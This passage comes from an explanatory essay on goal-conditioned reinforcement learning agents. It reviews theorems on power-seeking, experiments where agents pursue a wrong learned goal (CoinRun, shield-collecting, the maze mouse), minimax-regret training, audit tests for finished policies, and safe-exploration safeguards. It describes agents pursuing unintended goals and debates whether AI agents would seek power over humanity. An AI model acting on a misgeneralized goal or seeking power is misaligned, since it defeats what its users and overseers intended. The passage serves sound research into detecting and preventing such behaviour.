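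To turn this count into a prediction, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal of its own and that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set. They also assume finitely many states and actions, non-negative rewards, a high discount factor, and a new situation from which the agent cannot reach any training state. They list these as simplifying assumptions for later work to relax.

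Goal-conditioned agents fit the assumptions poorly. The user supplies the goal, so the result applies only if the network has also acquired a stable goal of its own. Wide coverage also makes the last condition less plausible, because an agent that has visited almost every state will seldom face a situation cut off from all its training states. If shutdown was among the training goals, training also constrains the swap.

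Philosophers disagree about how much such theorems establish. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that they don't support the strong claim behind warnings that artificial agents will disempower humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but adds that in many situations no relevant notion of power ranks the agent's options. The choice between the two doors is such a situation if we compare only which goals each door makes possible, since neither gives access to everything behind the other. If the left room also contained D, it would be at least as good as the right room under every set of weights. According to the 2025 paper, the theory should predict more when agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

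### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Experiments on goal misgeneralization show directly that agents can carry habits from training into new situations. A misgeneralizing agent remains competent but pursues something other than the intended goal, usually because both led to the same behaviour in training. In CoinRun, a platform game, researchers always placed the coin at the end of the level during training. When they moved it, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also describes a grid-world policy that goes to where its goal used to be.

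An example from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) is closer to an agent that keeps seeking resources it no longer needs. An agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after destroying all the monsters. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters, and they picked up shields no more often than a random agent. Collecting shields was useful in nearly all of the shorter episodes, so training did little to teach the agents when to stop.

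Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how rare such corrective situations can be. In one of their three environments, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" lead to different behavior only when the cheese is elsewhere. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of mazes, the mouse learned the wrong goal unless about 10 percent of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was similar in an environment with keys and chests, but only about 1 percent in one with cheese and a dish.

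Their explanation also applies to the two doors. If D has 1 percent of the training weight, a policy that always goes left still succeeds 99 percent of the time. Training that stops within one percentage point of the optimum can therefore leave this policy in place.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training for minimax regret instead. Regret is the best achievable return minus the policy's return, and an adversary chooses the training situations where regret is largest. For the policy that always goes left, regret is 1 on D and 0 on the other goals, so the adversary would choose D as the goal until the policy learned to reach it. They prove that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum stays within ε of the best return under any mix of the allowed situations.

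This differs from practising goals of intermediate difficulty. A policy that never reaches D has a success rate of zero there, so GoalGAN's range of success rates would exclude D along with impossible goals. Regret distinguishes D from an impossible goal, where regret is zero because even the best policy would fail.

In practice, the best achievable return has to be estimated. The adversaries used either the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a maze or the true maximum, which a separate algorithm computed. In the corner environment, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when 1 percent of the mazes made the distinction. When given the true maximum, the most flexible adversary still worked in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to 0.001 percent. With estimated returns, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests environment. If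 an agent has never done well in a situation, its highest past return underestimates what was possible there, so its regret looks small.

Because the study varied the mazes and gave the agent no commanded goals, its thresholds are only a rough guide to how much practice a neglected goal needs.

### An audit of the finished policy

An auditor can test directly whether the trained policy has inherited tendencies from the sampler. The auditor should first switch off the random actions added for exploration and obtain the mix of goals used in training updates, as it stood after relabeling.

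1. **Blank and mismatched goals.** Give the policy an unreadable goal, or one that the scene doesn't usually go with, and record where it ends up. Coordinates need care, because a row of zeros may be a real place such as the centre of the table. Compare the end points with the training mix and with the end points of an untrained policy.
2. **Goals already met.** Start the agent at its goal and see whether it stays. If a single touch counted as success in training, the policy may never have had a reason to stay. The auditor then needs a comparison policy that trained under the same rule with a different sampler.
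3. **Held-out goals.** Exclude some goals from both practice and relabeling, then ask for them. Check whether failed attempts end near heavily practised goals more often than near lightly practised ones at the same distance.
4. **Different samplers on identical data.** Freeze one buffer and train several policies on it, changing only the weights on the training goals. In the two-door case, the auditor would switch between the even mix and the one with 70 percent on D. If the choice of door under a blank goal switches too, the weights caused it.

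If a policy always takes the same door, a hundred episodes provide little more evidence than one, so the auditor should count independently trained policies instead of episodes. In the last test, the auditor can also use a separate buffer from each sampler and train a policy on every combination of buffer and weights. This separates the sampler's effect through the data from its effect through the updates.

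Researchers have published versions of most of these tests, but on other kinds of agents. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave vision-language-action models blank instructions. One model's success on a set of object-handling tasks hardly changed, although it fell substantially on longer tasks. When they changed the target named in the instruction, for instance from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero and the robot tended to go for the original object. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a meaningless string of letters produced nearly the same movements as the real instruction.

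Instructions may have more effect on newer models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff, 2026) found that two such models reacted strongly to empty instructions and to changes in direction words, but much less to rephrasing or to mentions of absent objects. *LangGap* (2026) provides 99 tasks with several instructions for each scene, so a policy cannot succeed by recognising the scene alone.

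A strong reaction to a blank goal can be intended. *NoMaD* (2023) hides the goal in half of the training examples so that one navigation policy can both reach goals and explore, and the policy explores when a user hides the goal. An auditor therefore has to know whether the blank input had a meaning in training before calling the reaction a fault.

*What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (2023) offers a template for testing held-out goals. It keeps only the recorded trajectories whose achieved goals lie in one region, such as the right side of a table, then tests movements to, from and within the left side.

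Two studies changed the training goals or tasks while keeping the data fixed. Zhou and colleagues changed the relabeled goals. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) changed the tasks, which are reward functions φ(s)ᵀz, where φ(s) describes a state's features and z is a list of weights on them. The usual method draws z uniformly from all directions. Bendib and colleagues instead draw it from a distribution fitted to behaviour in the recorded data, and keep the state descriptions and network design the same.

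Performance on new tasks rose by an average of 20 percent, with clear gains in 13 of 15 comparisons and similar results in the other two. Mixing evenly drawn tasks back in generally lowered performance. Most random directions reward things the agent can hardly change, so they barely distinguish good behaviour from bad. This is good evidence that how tasks are weighted in training affects the finished policy when capacity and training are limited, but it concerns competence rather than a preference for particular places.

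None of these studies tested whether agents trained with HER, Skew-Fit or MEGA still tend to seek coverage, and none ran a test like the one with goals already met.

### Ways to limit the push

If the problem is that the policy cannot read its goal, training can make it depend on the goal more. Lian and colleagues add an objective that rewards actions that make the instruction easier to infer than it is from the scene alone. Average success rose from 55.2 to 66.5 percent on a benchmark whose scenes differed from those in training. Zhou and colleagues train a second policy only on nearby goals, then train the main policy to match the second policy's responses to small changes in the state. The main policy also became more sensitive to its goal, and its success at moving a single cube with two distracting cubes on the table rose from 18 to 74 percent.

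A designer can also decide how the agent should respond to an unclear request. NoMaD trains its policy to explore when the goal input is blank, and the same technique could train it to stand still instead.

Restricting goals to positions on the table prevents the sampler from choosing the off-table goals that destabilised MEGA's stacking agent. However, narrowing the goal space also changes the agent's default behaviour. If the designer removes B and C from the two-door case and trains evenly on the remaining goals, the doors have equal weight and the agent no longer prefers the left one. Side effects remain possible, since the arm can still knock a block off the table on its way to a permitted goal.

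Filters keep the goal space but reject some practice goals. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) maintains a set of states that it estimates to be safe even under pessimistic assumptions. It explores uncertain states near its target within that set, following paths from which it can also return safely, and replans if the next step would leave the set. This would prevent much of the irreversible exploration that a rarity-seeking sampler encourages, if the safety estimates are sound.

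Other work applies safeguards at different points:

- *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) puts probabilistic safety constraints on the latent space from which it generates training scenarios.
- *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) trains a separate safety policy, aimed at preventing worst-case outcomes, alongside a goal-reaching policy that uses HER.
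- *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains an estimator to reject targets that the agent has proposed but cannot reach, and argues that this also reduces goal misgeneralization.

The agent never practises the goals that a filter removes, so the policy's response to them is unpredictable. If the designer filters out D and a user later asks for it, the agent may go through the left door. The deployed system should therefore refuse the goals that its training excluded.

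People can also guide the choice of practice goals. In the method of Torne and colleagues, called Human Guided Exploration, volunteers look at two states and say which is closer to the target. A network learns an estimated distance f from these answers, and the agent returns to an earlier state g with probability proportional to

exp(−β f(g))

before exploring at random from there. The setting β controls how far the method trusts the estimates. With distances of 1, 2 and 4 and β = 1, the three states get 71, 26 and 4 percent of the visits. At β = 0 they get equal shares. The agent therefore favours promising states without giving up on the others, which protects it against mistaken answers.

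Torne and colleagues collected comparisons from more than a hundred untrained people and also used the method on physical robots. The volunteers didn't have to answer at fixed times, because the network provides guidance between their judgements. This guidance should reduce pointless coverage, but it makes exploration safer only if unsafe states also look far from the target, since the volunteers judge distance, not danger.

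Later work doesn't always use human feedback to influence which goals the agent pursues. In *CueLearner* (2025), people give relative feedback on the agent's behaviour, and a model trained on this feedback adjusts the actions that the agent proposes. This can steer exploration with few labels, but it wouldn't correct a sampler that picks bad goals.
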